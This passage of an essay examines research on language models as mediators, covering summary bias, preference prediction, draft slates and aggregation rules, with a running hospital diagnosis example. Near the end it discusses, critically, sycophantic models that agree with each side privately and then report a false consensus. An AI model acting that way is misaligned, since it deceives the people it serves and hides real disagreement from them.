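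People also use mediation for their own ends. *Harmony, Peacemaking, and Power* (2006), an article on African mediation, accepts that talk of harmony can help maintain inequality, but adds that disputants use it to seek redress and bring about change. Some people want an outsider's method. Loode found that participants who had given up time and money to attend a workshop expected to learn something new. At a workshop in Vanuatu, local chiefs were uneasy that the facilitators mostly wrote down the chiefs' own knowledge, and asked what they would get in return.

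The critics are right that the method isn't free of culture. But they haven't shown how much this affects who gets what, because they rely on theory and practitioners' experience rather than measured comparisons of outcomes. The defenders' point about adapting the method should apply well to a language model, which can change its procedure on request. But someone has to ask, and a team that has never seen another procedure may not know it can ask for one.

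### A benchmark with a goal built in

A mediator also needs a goal, and whoever builds or tests the model has to choose it. CC-Mediation, the benchmark whose timing test most models failed, shows how much that choice matters. Lee and colleagues built it from 1,661 synthetic dialogues, 1,503 for training and 158 for testing. Each dialogue starts from a scenario that pairs speakers from two countries whose answers to the World Values Survey differ on some point. The simulated speakers discuss something harmless, such as choosing a gift, until one of them brings up the difference in a style the researchers specify. A mediator then sends a message, and the speakers continue talking.

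Lee and colleagues score what follows on a six-stage scale of intercultural sensitivity that Milton Bennett introduced in 1986. The remarks in the last column are invented for the diagnosis case.

| Score | Stage | The speaker's attitude | How a doctor might sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Denial | Notices no cultural difference | "Just pick a rule. It makes no odds to me." |
| 1 | Defense | Sees the difference as a threat | "Here we tell people the truth. You hide it." |
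| 2 | Minimization | Assumes everybody is alike underneath | "Deep down, every patient wants to know." |
| 3 | Acceptance | Treats the other view as equally valid | "Your way is as legitimate as ours." |
| 4 | Adaptation | Can argue from inside the other view | "As her son, I'd want to be there before she heard." |
| 5 | Integration | Moves easily between several views | "I grew up with both customs and use both." |

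Bennett meant the scale to describe a person's lasting outlook, but Lee and colleagues apply it to single remarks. Every conflict starts at one of the three lowest stages, and each stage calls for a different response. With Denial, the mediator gently points out the cultural difference. With Defense, the mediator plays down the contrast and stresses shared concerns. With Minimization, the mediator draws each speaker's attention to their own culture, to show that what they took for common sense is particular to their group.

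After each turn, a language model estimates how likely it is that the speaker is at each stage. The first metric, trajectory AUC (short for "area under the curve"), uses only the likeliest stage. If $\hat{s}(t)$ is that stage at turn $t$ and $\hat{s}_{\text{pre}}$ is the stage just before the mediator spoke, the speaker's progress is

$$p(t) = \hat{s}(t) - \hat{s}_{\text{pre}}$$

and the metric averages this progress over the rest of the conversation, with time $\tau$ rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

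$$\text{AUC} = \int_0^1 p(\tau)\, d\tau$$

A speaker who goes from Defense to Acceptance at once and stays there scores 2. One who slides back halfway through scores about 1.

The second metric, the signed Wasserstein distance, uses all the probabilities. Let $F_{\text{pre}}(i)$ and $F_{\text{post}}(i)$ be the estimated chances, before and after, that the speaker is at stage $i$ or lower. Then

$$W_1 = \pm \sum_{i=0}^{4} \left| F_{\text{pre}}(i) - F_{\text{post}}(i) \right|$$

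with a plus sign if the average stage rose and a minus sign if it fell. Suppose the judge first gives Defense 80% and Minimization 20%, and later gives Minimization and Acceptance 50% each. The sum is $0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3$, so the speaker has moved up by 1.3 stages.

### What guidance and training changed

Lee and colleagues had six models write the mediator's message at the right turn, first without guidance and then with a description of the speaker's stage and the recommended response. For a third score, another model rated how well the message carried out the recommended response, from 1 to 5. Each cell shows the result without guidance, then with it.

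| Mediator | Trajectory AUC | Signed $W_1$ | Fit with the recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.44 → 1.54 | 0.76 → 0.81 | 3.34 → 4.87 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.28 → 1.48 | 0.82 → 0.99 | 3.75 → 5.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.25 → 1.45 | 0.74 → 0.96 | 3.81 → 4.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.68 → 0.85 | 0.75 → 0.93 | 4.51 → 3.57 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 → 0.75 | 0.81 → 0.78 | 3.34 → 3.20 |
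| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.69 → 0.74 | 0.66 → 0.79 | 3.20 → 3.69 |

The benchmark's reference messages averaged 1.64 on the first metric and 1.54 on the second. Because the models are old, the pattern of scores matters more than their levels. With guidance, the three strongest models carried out the recommended response almost perfectly, but the speakers moved only 0.1 to 0.2 of a stage further. Either the choice of response matters less than the theory implies, or simulated speakers become more accepting after almost any friendly message. The main results don't include a score for conversations with no mediator, which would help distinguish these explanations.

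The researchers also used simple classifiers to identify the speaker's stage from the internal activity of three of the smaller models. The classifiers were right about 95% of the time before a model wrote its unguided message, but only 83% of the time afterwards. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models detect the stage but lose that information while writing. Gemma fits that explanation poorly, because guidance fully restored its internal signal without improving its messages.

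Fine-tuning on the benchmark's dialogues, which had largely fixed the timing, also improved the messages of the two larger models it was tried on. When the original and trained versions both stepped in at the right turn, the score for how well the message fit the recommended response rose from 2.90 to 4.69 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.06 to 4.21 for Gemma. The score for the speakers' own progress also rose, but the increase was small enough that it could be due to chance.

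In another test relevant to any mediator between cultures, Lee and colleagues retrained the models without any scenario involving China, Canada or Japan and then tested them on those scenarios. The two larger models' fit fell to about 2. Leaving out a whole value topic lowered it much less, to 3.6 and 4.1. The researchers take this to mean that the models depend on having seen the particular cultures, which would be an accuracy gap. But leaving out the three countries removed more than half of the dialogues, so some of the drop may come from having less training data.

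### Agreement and acceptance

Lee and colleagues define the task as shifting one of the speakers towards seeing cultures as equally valid. This is different from reaching an agreement, as one of the benchmark's examples shows. Adam, a Chinese law student, and Ali, a Canadian medical student, have to choose a gift for a friend who has got into medical school. Ali says that making one's parents proud is a universal value, and Adam disagrees. Without a mediator, they argue, drop the subject and settle on a gift basket with room for both their ideas, but Ali's last remark gets the label Defense. With a mediator, who asks how their families celebrate, both start to explain their own backgrounds and every remark gets the label Acceptance, but six turns later they still haven't chosen a gift.

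The benchmark counts the second conversation as the success. Its instructions also tell the speakers never to change their position and ban phrases like "You've convinced me". That makes the benchmark a poor test of whether a mediator can help people settle anything.

The scale also tends to give low scores to people who believe that some things are right for everybody. A doctor on Side A may hold that every patient on earth has a right to know. A doctor on Side B may believe that God requires children to care for dying parents, wherever they live. If they say so, both would probably score 2 out of 5 (Minimization). To score a 3, each must treat the other's view as equally valid, which means no longer claiming that the right or the duty holds for everyone.

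A defender of the scale could say that accepting a difference doesn't mean giving in, and the speakers in the benchmark's examples do keep their preferences. That defense works less well for a doctor who thinks the other hospital's rule wrongs its patients than it does for a disagreement about gifts. The doctor knows that cultures differ, but the benchmark is unlikely to distinguish this moral objection from Minimization, the belief that people are all alike underneath, because one of its prompts lists "universal value" as a sign of Minimization. The benchmark's target is very close to the second-order morality that Cobb found in human mediation, but it now comes with a score that developers can train a model to raise.

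The idea of Minimization is still useful, and it applies to mediators too. If a model opens the hospital talks by presenting the patient's right to know as the topic, it is treating one culture's habit as the neutral baseline and would itself score a 2 on Bennett's scale.

Human ratings give another reason for caution about the target. Six raters read thirty conversations and said whether the mediator's message would bring them to see the other speaker's view as "real, legitimate, and equally valid". Their answers correlated fairly well with trajectory AUC (0.64). The correlation fell to 0.37 when they were asked whether the message had helped the two speakers understand each other's positions. On that question, high-scoring conversations averaged 3.62 out of 5 and low-scoring ones 3.31.

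Lee and colleagues themselves warn that an accepting remark may only be a way of saving face or avoiding conflict. If Side B's doctors consider it rude to contradict a guest, they could score well without having accepted anything. The researchers also note that all the dialogues are in English, which leaves out the advantage a more fluent party has in real talks. They add that real conflicts may involve emotions and hostility that simulated speakers don't reproduce, and that pairing countries with values risks reinforcing stereotypes.

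Lee and colleagues' most serious warning is that somebody could use a model with these skills to manipulate people, or to suppress legitimate disagreement by calling it ethnocentric. They therefore ask anyone who deploys such a model to tell people, if they don't already know, that it is meant to change their stance. For the hospitals, that would mean telling both teams before the talks whether the mediator's job is to find a rule they can both accept or to change how they see each other.

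## Hearing and summarizing each side

Once the teams have agreed on the issue, the mediator summarizes each side's account back to them. The Habermas Machine does something similar when it condenses everybody's paragraphs into one group statement. The mediator isn't supposed to add anything to a summary, but it still has to decide which points matter most, which ones are really the same, and how to word them.

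Suppose a doctor on Side B writes this:

> "We never lie to a patient. The family hears first so that somebody is already sitting with her when she learns. If she asks me directly, I answer."

A model might summarize it for Side A like this:

> "Side B prefers to withhold the diagnosis at first, so that the family can protect the patient from distress."

This summary *ranks* the doctor's points, keeping the point about who hears first but dropping the promises not to lie and to answer a direct question. Those two promises might matter most to Side A, because they partly meet its objection. The summary also *merges* two ideas, treating the doctor's wish for the patient to have company when she learns the news as a wish to protect her from distress. Finally, it *replaces* the doctor's "hears first" with "withhold", which suggests keeping back something the patient is owed.

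The model could also have erred in Side B's favour by writing "Side B makes sure that no patient faces bad news alone", which omits that the family learns the news before the patient does. A longer summary would leave out less, but every summary leaves something out, and the choice of what to keep depends on somebody's view of what matters.

That doesn't make every summary unfair. The two teams could agree on a rule for what to keep, such as whatever the other side needs to know to make an offer. The practical worry is that a model's choices might repeatedly work against the same people.

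### Whose opinions get lost

In 2025, researchers built a test of this called DeliberationBank. They collected 300 opinions on each of ten questions. Five of the questions were yes-or-no policy questions, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone, and five were open questions, such as how AI had changed people's lives. They also gathered 4,500 human judgements of summaries, in which people rated how well a summary reflected their own view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

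Researchers often use a language model to judge tests like this, but such judges agreed only weakly with people, so the team trained a small model on the human judgements. Its estimates of how well a summary reflected a person's view correlated at 0.50 with the person's own rating, which was better than the alternatives but still moderate.

This judge then scored summaries by 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. On a scale from 0 to 1, their overall scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.62. Giving the models more opinions improved the summaries, but only up to about 100 opinions.

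To find out whether the models represented some people less well than others, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about AI. They also asked the participants, all in the United States, whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Every model represented those who said yes less well than everybody else. The gap was as large as 0.08 on the tariff question and about 0.02 on the AI question.

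For all ten original questions, the researchers also used software to pick out opinions that were unlike the rest. These scored 0.036 lower on average than the other opinions, while opinions picked at random differed by only 0.001. The gap for minority opinions is modest, since the best and worst models differed by between 0.05 and 0.1 on this measure. But it was between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model, so switching models would hardly reduce it.

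Some of the gap may be fair. If a tenth of the group holds a view and gets a tenth of the summary, those people will probably feel less well represented than the majority. The judge may also be worse at reading unusual opinions. But people with minority views did worse under both ways of identifying them, so the gap is unlikely to be just a measurement error.

A numerical minority also differs from a cultural one. If each hospital sends five people, the two sides are equal in number, so a study of Americans with unusual opinions can't show whether a model would summarize Side B badly. The finding applies more directly to people who disagree with their own colleagues. If the model wrote one summary for each team, it would be most likely to leave out the views of the young oncologist on Side B and the nurse on Side A.

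### Speaking order, language and party

Other researchers tested how well five models summarized debates in the European Parliament. For each speaker, they used the debate summary to reconstruct what that person had argued, then compared the reconstruction with a summary of the actual speech. A score near zero meant that the speaker's argument was almost entirely missing from the debate summary.

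Speaking order had the largest effect. The table gives scores calculated from the regression curves the researchers fitted for four of the models. Each cell shows the score for a summary written in one step, followed by the score for a "hierarchical" summary, in which the model first extracts each speaker's issues, positions, arguments and proposals and then combines them.

| Model | First speaker | Middle speaker | Last speaker |
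|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.33 → 0.26 | 0.21 → 0.20 | 0.23 → 0.19 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.25 → 0.26 | 0.20 → 0.27 | 0.19 → 0.24 |
| Mistral | 0.12 → 0.13 | 0.08 → 0.14 | 0.22 → 0.14 |
| Phi-4 | 0.15 → 0.12 | 0.08 → 0.13 | 0.32 → 0.12 |

In Claude's one-step summaries, a speaker in the middle of the debate scored about a third lower than the first speaker. The two small models favoured the last speaker and often left out the middle ones. The hierarchical method evened out the scores for all four models. GPT-4.1's middle and last speakers scored higher, while Claude's scores became more equal mainly because its first speakers scored lower. Telling the models to pay attention to every speaker improved the two larger models' average accuracy but didn't reliably fix the order effect. With Claude, it mostly helped early speakers.

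These models are old now, and order doesn't always matter. The DeliberationBank study tested GPT-5-mini and a Qwen model for the same effect, using lists of 500 and 1,000 comments, and found no consistent pattern. The results may differ because the parliamentary test checked whether each speaker got credit for their own points. In a list of 1,000 comments, someone else has probably made the same point, so a view can still appear in the summary even if the model omits one person's comment.

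The hospital talks are closer to the parliamentary debates, with few participants and fairly detailed statements. If Side A's five statements came before Side B's five, Claude's curve would give Side A an average of about 0.25 and Side B about 0.21. The hospitals could avoid this by mixing the two teams' statements. Some statements would still fall in the middle, but they wouldn't usually come from the same side.

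The effect of language was smaller than that of speaking order but harder to remove. Models less faithfully summarized what was said by speakers of "lower-resource" languages, which have relatively little text available for training. This was true even when the models worked from the Parliament's official translations, and the hierarchical method didn't fix it. Letting Side B's doctors write in their own language would help them express themselves, but some of what they wrote might still be lost in the summary.

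Most of the models also summarized speakers from left-of-centre parties more fully. Claude summarized the group called The Left most faithfully, and the right-wing Identity and Democracy group was among those it summarized least faithfully. This was mainly because the summaries omitted less of what left-of-centre speakers had said. With the small models, this difference became measurable only after the hierarchical method had reduced the number of speakers they left out.

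This is some of the most direct evidence that a model's value lean can affect its work as a mediator, because the models were summarizing real arguments rather than answering a survey. But the researchers don't know what caused the difference. Speakers from some parties may make points that are easier to summarize. A better test would give a model two versions of a speech that differ only in the side they support.

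### When the preference predictor misreads one side

A model can also get people's views wrong without writing a summary. The Habermas Machine's preference predictor, for example, fills in everyone's ballots in the simulated election, so a side whose preferences it predicts less accurately loses influence.

Suppose five doctors from each hospital are choosing between two drafts. All five on Side A prefer draft $X$, and all five on Side B prefer draft $Y$, so a real vote would be a tie. The predictor gets each Side A doctor's preference right 90% of the time and each Side B doctor's right 70% of the time. The expected number of predicted votes for $X$ is

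$$5 \times 0.9 + 5 \times 0.3 = 6$$

which leaves four for $Y$. If the errors are independent, $X$ wins the simulated election about 66% of the time, $Y$ wins about 10% of the time, and the rest are ties.

In general, if the predictor is right about a person with probability $p$, that person's ballot supports their real choice with probability $p$ and opposes it with probability $1-p$. Their average influence is therefore

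$$w = p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$$

This is 0.8 for a Side A doctor and 0.4 for a Side B doctor, so Side B would need ten people to match Side A's five. If the predictor were right 70% of the time for each side, the election would be less reliable but wouldn't favour either side.

The participants later cast real votes, but only on the drafts they see. If the simulated election has already eliminated the draft that Side B's doctors would have liked best, they can't vote for it. They could ask for something similar in their critiques, but they would have to think of it themselves.

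Tessler and colleagues argue that a fair predictor should be equally accurate for everyone and meet a minimum standard for each person. They worry most about under-represented groups, people who struggle to put their views into words, and people who write most naturally in non-standard English or another language. Several of Side B's doctors might belong to the last group.

One correction they propose is to replace the predictor's single best guess with a range of possible preferences and its confidence in each. Another is to use an aggregation rule whose result a few wrong ballots can't easily change. They accept that neither would fully remove a bias in the predictor.

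A simple way of using confidence would make things worse for Side B in the hospital example. Suppose the predictor splits each ballot according to its accuracy, so that a Side B doctor who seems to prefer $Y$ gives 0.7 of a vote to $Y$ and 0.3 to $X$. A correct guess helps the doctor by 0.4 votes and a wrong one hurts by the same amount, for an average influence of $0.7 \times 0.4 - 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.16$. The same calculation gives 0.64 for a Side A doctor, so each Side B doctor would have a quarter of a Side A doctor's influence instead of half.

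The hospitals could instead keep the best guesses and count each of Side B's predicted ballots twice. That would give the two sides equal influence on average, but it would make the result more erratic, and someone would first have to measure how accurate the predictor was for each side.

It would be better to make the predictions more accurate. Tessler and colleagues recommend training data from people with a wide range of backgrounds, opinions and ways of writing. They report that the Habermas Machine's predictor, though small and already dated, beat a large general-purpose model because its designers had trained it on people's real rankings. So a newer chatbot won't necessarily predict better. People over 65 were under-represented among the 2,110 participants who supplied the machine's training data. The machine did equally well with a representative sample of the British population, but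 Tessler and colleagues say it needs separate tests on different groups.

They also suggest that the system could ask a clarifying question whenever its prediction of what someone wants is uncertain. That would work well if the predictor had low confidence in its prediction about the Side B doctor, but if it predicted with high confidence that the doctor wanted to hide diagnoses, the system wouldn't ask. The doctor would then have to see the prediction and correct it, which Tessler and colleagues also propose.

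### Counting opinions before writing

Telling a model to be fair seems to do little to make its summaries fairer. *REFER* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2025) compared that instruction with a more concrete one, in which the model counts how many of the source texts express each opinion and then writes a summary that reflects the counts. The idea comes from the finding in psychology that people often reason better about "30 out of 100" than about an abstract probability.

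Researchers had five models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, summarize sets of eight product reviews or thirty political tweets. Opinion was evenly split in some sets and split three to one in others. One measure compared the balance of opinion in the summary with that in the original texts, and a lower score meant a closer match. Adding "be fair with your output" to a plain request hardly changed that score, and in several cases made it slightly worse. For GPT-4o on product reviews, it rose from 28.4 to 29.7.

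Counting without extra instructions gave mixed results. It worked better when Huang and colleagues combined it with step-by-step reasoning. On product reviews, adding counting to step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from 30.2 to 25.9, but raised the score of the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 25.5 to 30.0. In one example they examined, the Llama model had skipped the counting.

The best results came from giving the model the correct counts. This is rarely possible with thousands of online comments, but the hospitals could easily do it by asking each of the ten participants to state a position. However, they would have to decide which positions to count. If the options were "for patient autonomy" and "against patient autonomy", the summary could report the counts accurately and still describe Side B in Side A's terms.

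### Settling the content before the words

Another approach is to decide what a summary will contain before a language model writes it. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, tried this on film reviews. One model read each review and recorded whether the critic was positive or negative about seven fixed aspects, including the plot, the script and the performances. A formula then combined these records into a single set of judgements, which a language model turned into prose.

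The formula comes from a branch of logic called belief merging. Let $K_i$ be the record of critic $i$'s opinions, and let $\omega$ be a possible overall verdict on every aspect. The method measures the distance $d$ between the verdict and each critic's record, combines the distances with a function $f$, and looks for the verdict with the smallest total:

$$D(\omega) = f\big(d(\omega, K_1), \dots, d(\omega, K_n)\big)$$

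The choice of $f$ can change the verdict. Suppose three doctors on a team favour a waiting period before the patient hears and two oppose it. If $f$ adds up the distances, the majority wins, because two people disagree with a verdict in favour and three disagree with a verdict against. If $f$ counts only the distance for the person who disagrees most, the two verdicts are tied. Aghaebe and colleagues average tied verdicts, which would produce a "mixed" one. Neither function is neutral, but the teams could at least see which one the mediator was using and argue about it.

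The researchers compared belief merging with other methods, including one that gave a model all the reviews and asked it to fuse them into a single text. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries from 1 to 10. On how well they preserved disagreement between critics, Llama 3.2 3B scored 1.2 with the fusing method and 6.4 with belief merging. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 3.3 to 6.8, while Qwen3-14B, already good at this, rose only from 6.4 to 6.7. GPT-5 also handled disagreement well without belief merging. The approach therefore helps weak models most and may add little to a current one.

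The scores also come from a language model, and language model judges agreed only weakly with people on the summaries of public opinion. The researchers inspected summaries for 50 films themselves and saw the same general pattern, but they already knew what pattern to look for.

### Coverage and wording

These fixes mainly address *unequal coverage*, where a summary leaves out some people's views or gives them too little weight. They do much less about *loaded wording*, where a summary includes a view but describes it in terms that favour the other side.

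| Fix | Unequal coverage | Loaded wording |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting each speaker's points first | Reduces the effect of speaking order | Not tested |
| Counting opinions | Helps some larger models | Not tested, and the labels may be loaded |
| Belief merging | Large gains for weak models | Not tested, and somebody has to choose the aspects |

Belief merging could even make loaded wording harder to remove. A list of aspects for films is fairly uncontroversial, but a list for the hospitals might include "respect for autonomy", "honesty" and "emotional protection". The doctor on Side B would then get a negative mark for autonomy and a positive one for emotional protection before the model started writing. The doctor's actual reason, that nobody should hear such news alone, would already be lost, and the model could not restore it by writing carefully.

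Loaded wording is also hard to measure. A program that counts opinions would put "the family hears first" and "the doctor withholds the diagnosis" in the same category. Asking readers whether a summary is neutral may not reveal much either. In the DeliberationBank test, the 18 models' neutrality scores differed by only about 0.02. The models may have been about equally neutral, or the ratings may have missed differences in wording.

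Extractive summaries, an older method that Aghaebe and colleagues discuss as a forerunner of today's systems, consist of sentences copied from the original texts. They read less smoothly and can be repetitive, but they keep the original wording. A mediator could tell Side A that the doctor wrote "If she asks me directly, I answer", and nobody would have to wonder whether the model had paraphrased it fairly. The model would still have to choose which sentences to copy, and a quotation can mislead without its context. The doctor is in the best position to notice such problems, provided the mediator shows the summary to Side B before sending it to Side A.

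## Choosing the common ground

Suppose each hospital team has accepted the model's summary of its position, and the model now has to draft a rule. Several rules might satisfy both teams, but Side A would prefer some and Side B others. Either team can veto a rule it finds unacceptable, but the model still chooses among the rest. If it keeps choosing the ones Side A prefers, it isn't neutral.

### Several acceptable agreements

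Countries have faced this problem when dividing up the radio spectrum. All of them would have been worse off without an agreement. But many possible agreements lay on the Pareto frontier, as Krasner points out in *Global Communications and National Power*, and the countries' relative bargaining power largely determined which one they reached.

A defender of the skewed model could argue that without a mediator, the larger hospital might get its way, and that a model with a mild lean towards Side A could still produce a fairer rule. This may be a good reason to use the model, but it doesn't make the model neutral.

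The economist Schelling (1980) explains in *The Strategy of Conflict* how a mediator with no authority can still favour one side. When a bystander starts directing cars in a traffic jam, drivers obey because even those who wait longest get through sooner than they would without help. The bystander has only "the power of suggestion", but can use it to send one street's cars ahead of another's. Schelling also compares the white line down the middle of a road to a mediator. The line could be well off centre before drivers on the narrow side gained by ignoring it.

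A first draft can have the same effect as that line. If the model proposes that patients hear first and families hear later the same day, the teams may spend the afternoon arguing about how many hours should separate the two conversations. Unlike the drivers, the teams can stop and write their own draft if they have time and think of a different kind of rule.

### A fair count over a skewed slate

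Suppose the model writes three drafts for the hospitals, and in all three the patient hears first. The table shows invented approval rates for two staffs of equal size. The last row is a draft the model never wrote.

| Draft | Side A | Side B | Lower rate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient hears first, then the doctor helps tell the family | 95% | 70% | 70 | 165 |
| Patient hears first, with a relative waiting next door | 90% | 72% | 72 | 162 |
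| Patient hears first, family only with written consent | 97% | 60% | 60 | 157 |
| *Never written:* patient and a chosen relative hear together | 84% | 84% | 84 | 168 |

Each side would sign any of the four, if we assume that a majority of its staff is enough. To pick a winner, the hospitals need an aggregation rule. One option is to choose the draft whose less satisfied side is happiest. If $a(x)$ and $b(x)$ are the two sides' approval rates for draft $x$, this *egalitarian* rule picks

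$$\arg\max_x \min\{a(x), b(x)\}$$

Of the model's three drafts, the first rule picks the one with the relative next door. A *utilitarian* rule instead maximizes the sum $a(x) + b(x)$ and picks the draft in which the doctor helps tell the family. The *Nash* rule maximizes the product $a(x) \cdot b(x)$ and here picks the same draft as the utilitarian rule. All three rules would have picked the missing draft if it had been among the options.

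People could reasonably dispute either rule. The utilitarian rule lets a large gain for Side A make up for a loss to Side B. The egalitarian rule prevents that, but it would also choose a draft at 72/72 over one at 95/71, lowering Side A's approval by 23 points to raise Side B's by one. However, even a fair rule gives a skewed result if the drafts it chooses from are skewed. In this example, switching from the utilitarian to the egalitarian rule raises Side B's approval only from 70% to 72%, while adding the missing draft raises it to 84%.

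The skew would also be easy to overlook. The missing draft has a total approval of 168, only three points more than the best of the others, so someone judging the mediator by that measure would think it had done nearly as well as possible.

The Habermas Machine counts rankings instead of approval rates. Tessler and colleagues are wary of adding up scores because one person's strength of feeling may not be comparable with another's, and because people can exaggerate. But rankings show only which drafts people prefer, not whether they would accept the others. Suppose five people from each hospital rank all four drafts, including the missing one, and everybody follows their own side's order of approval. Side B's five put the joint conversation first and Side A's five put it last. Every head-to-head contest then ends five to five, and something other than the votes has to break the tie. If Side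 A sent a sixth person, the written-consent draft would beat each of the others by six to five, even though Side B likes it least.

All these numbers are invented, and a draft that 84% of both sides like may not exist in a real dispute. If it doesn't, a mediator does no harm by failing to write it. But the hospitals can't tell from the slate alone whether a better draft is missing.

### Where the drafts come from

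Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that they built no mechanism into the Habermas Machine to make its drafts diverse or representative, and only stopped the generator from proposing identical drafts. The drafts could therefore be skewed, and participants could feel badly represented by them even if the machine counted every vote correctly.

They suggest that a slate should, on average, reflect the group's opinions in proportion, though individual drafts may lean one way. The hospitals could try this by requiring three family-first drafts to match the three patient-first ones. If approval for the new drafts mirrored approval for the old ones, the egalitarian rule would produce a tie between 90/72 and 72/90, decided by a coin toss. That would be fair to both sides over many disputes, but the hospitals have only one, and a balanced slate could still lack a draft that suits both. Tessler and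 colleagues recognize this limit, noting that common ground often comes from combining views in a new way, which averaging the opening positions would not reveal.

Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, argue that voting on a language model's drafts gives the model a new form of agenda control unless something makes the drafting fair. They propose building fairness into the drafting with a program that assembles the statement one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each participant, a language model prompted with that person's opinion estimates how likely the person would be to continue the text in each possible way. The program scores a statement by how well it suits the participant it suits least, and searches for the statement with the highest score.

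They tested this on three questions from the Habermas Machine's data. Their measure, egalitarian perplexity, is

$$\text{EPPL}(X) = \max_i \, \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log \pi_i(a_t \mid a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})\right)$$

where $X$ is a statement of $L$ tokens $a_1, \dots, a_L$, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that the model standing in for person $i$ gives to each token. A lower score means a better fit for the person the statement fits worst. The best search method scored 2.87, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 35% per token. Picking the best of four complete drafts scored 6.35, and a version of the Habermas Machine built from prompts scored 9.67.

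I don't expect those gaps to carry over to real people's approval, because the search was scored on the same measure it optimized, and one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, both wrote the statements and stood in for the participants.

In a separate test on opinions about abortion, the stand-ins' estimates also matched people's actual ratings only weakly. The search can only choose among continuations the underlying model generates. If that model rarely describes illness as something that happens to a family, the search is unlikely to find the sentence Side B would have wanted.

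Blair and Larson also prove that, under the Nash rule, the best result from a reduced set of texts can be worse than the best overall by any factor if the missing texts are the ones both people value most. This is a worst case. In the hospital example, the product falls by only about 6%, and the harm lies in who bears the loss.

Another approach is to let agents representing the participants write the drafts. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of absent users. Each agent ranks the drafts and can add its own if it judges that an important position is missing. For ten deliberations, the researchers compared the site's winning statements with those from nine other methods. Two language models judged whether each user would prefer a given statement to one that a model had written in a single step.

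| Who wrote the drafts | How the votes were counted | Preferred, first judge | Preferred, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' agents, on the site | Schulze | 62% | 93% |
| Users' agents, on the site | Bradley–Terry | 57% | 88% |
| One central model | Bradley–Terry | 24% | 36% |
| Users' agents, each keeping to its user's opinion | Bradley–Terry | 20% | 37% |

The results depended heavily on the source of the drafts and only slightly on the counting method. The last row shows that having each side write down what it already thinks isn't enough. On the site, agents could read everybody's opinions before drafting. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the site's drafts had accumulated over weeks and no human judged the results. Still, it supports the idea that the slate deserves at least as much attention as the voting rule.

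However, agents can introduce their own skew. In one deliberation, agents wrote 54 opinions without consulting their users, and 36 of them began with the same phrase. Opinions varied more when the agent first interviewed its user on the topic, though there were only 33 such opinions. The hospital teams would do better to write some drafts themselves after reading each other's statements.

### Agreement on a word

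A draft can also win approval by being vague. Suppose the model adds a fifth draft: "Both hospitals will protect the dignity of every patient." Perhaps 98% of each staff would approve, so it would beat all the others under the egalitarian, utilitarian and Nash rules. But it would not settle who hears first.

*Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View* (2026) distinguishes a consensus statement, which different people can agree on, from a compromise, which has to leave both parties better off than they would be without it. The sentence about dignity is a consensus statement but hardly a compromise, because every doctor can carry on as before.

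Low and colleagues found signs of this trade-off on their site. A statement that stays close to everybody's view tends to become generic, but naming a deadline or a person responsible loses some support. Two judges rated how easily someone could act on the site's winning statements, which scored 2.2 and 1.5 on a five-point scale. Telling a single model to be specific raised the scores to 3.9 and 2.9. The judges disagreed about how often users would prefer the specific statement to the ordinary single-step one, with one estimating 26% of the time and the other 87%. Tessler and colleagues warn that optimizing for endorsement in very large groups might produce short, bland texts.

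A vague word such as "dignity" can matter a great deal later. McCrudden (2008), in *Human Dignity and Judicial Interpretation of Human Rights*, argues that there is little common understanding of what dignity requires beyond a minimum core. Its meaning varies considerably between jurisdictions, and sometimes within one over time.

Suppose both hospitals sign the sentence about dignity. A month later, an elderly woman's tests come back, and her son asks the doctor to wait before telling her. Side A thinks dignity means telling her the truth about her body, while Side B thinks it means sparing her the news until her family is ready to support her. Somebody now has to interpret the word, and if the network's guidelines already define dignity as a patient's right to decide, Side A wins. If the model had written "compassion" instead, the same guidelines might not have settled the dispute. The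 choice of shared word can therefore decide the dispute after the vote, and the approval rates would not reveal this, because each side voted for its own reading.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that a user and a chatbot may both say "fairness" without meaning the same thing. Vishwarupe and colleagues think training on human preferences makes this worse, because it teaches models to agree with whoever they are talking to. They want models to bring value conflicts into the open instead of smoothing them over. Their argument concerns one user at a time, but the risk seems greater for a mediator that meets each side alone. It could agree with Side A's idea of dignity in one private session and Side B's in the next, then report that both sides want dignity.

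When people disagree about an abstraction, one way out is to move to particulars. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, observes that people in legal disputes do this, and often agree on a result and a modest reason for it without agreeing on any deep principle. The two hospital teams might never agree on what dignity is, but they might still agree that a doctor will tell the woman and her son together on the day the results arrive.

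Abstract agreements can be useful too. In a later essay, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), Sunstein says that agreement on phrases such as "freedom of speech" is crucial to making constitutions, because it lets people who disagree about a great deal set up a state together. A sentence about dignity could similarly open the hospitals' document, as long as everybody knows it leaves the hard question open. Before the teams sign, the mediator could ask each to apply the text separately to a few cases like the woman's, since different answers would show that they agree on a word but not yet on a rule.

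### Whether agreement should be the goal

Every method discussed so far assumes that the mediator should look for agreement. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that seeking agreement is itself a value, and that the designers of the Habermas Machine built it in. Its procedure always produces a winning statement, so it can't end with the finding that two positions are irreconcilable.

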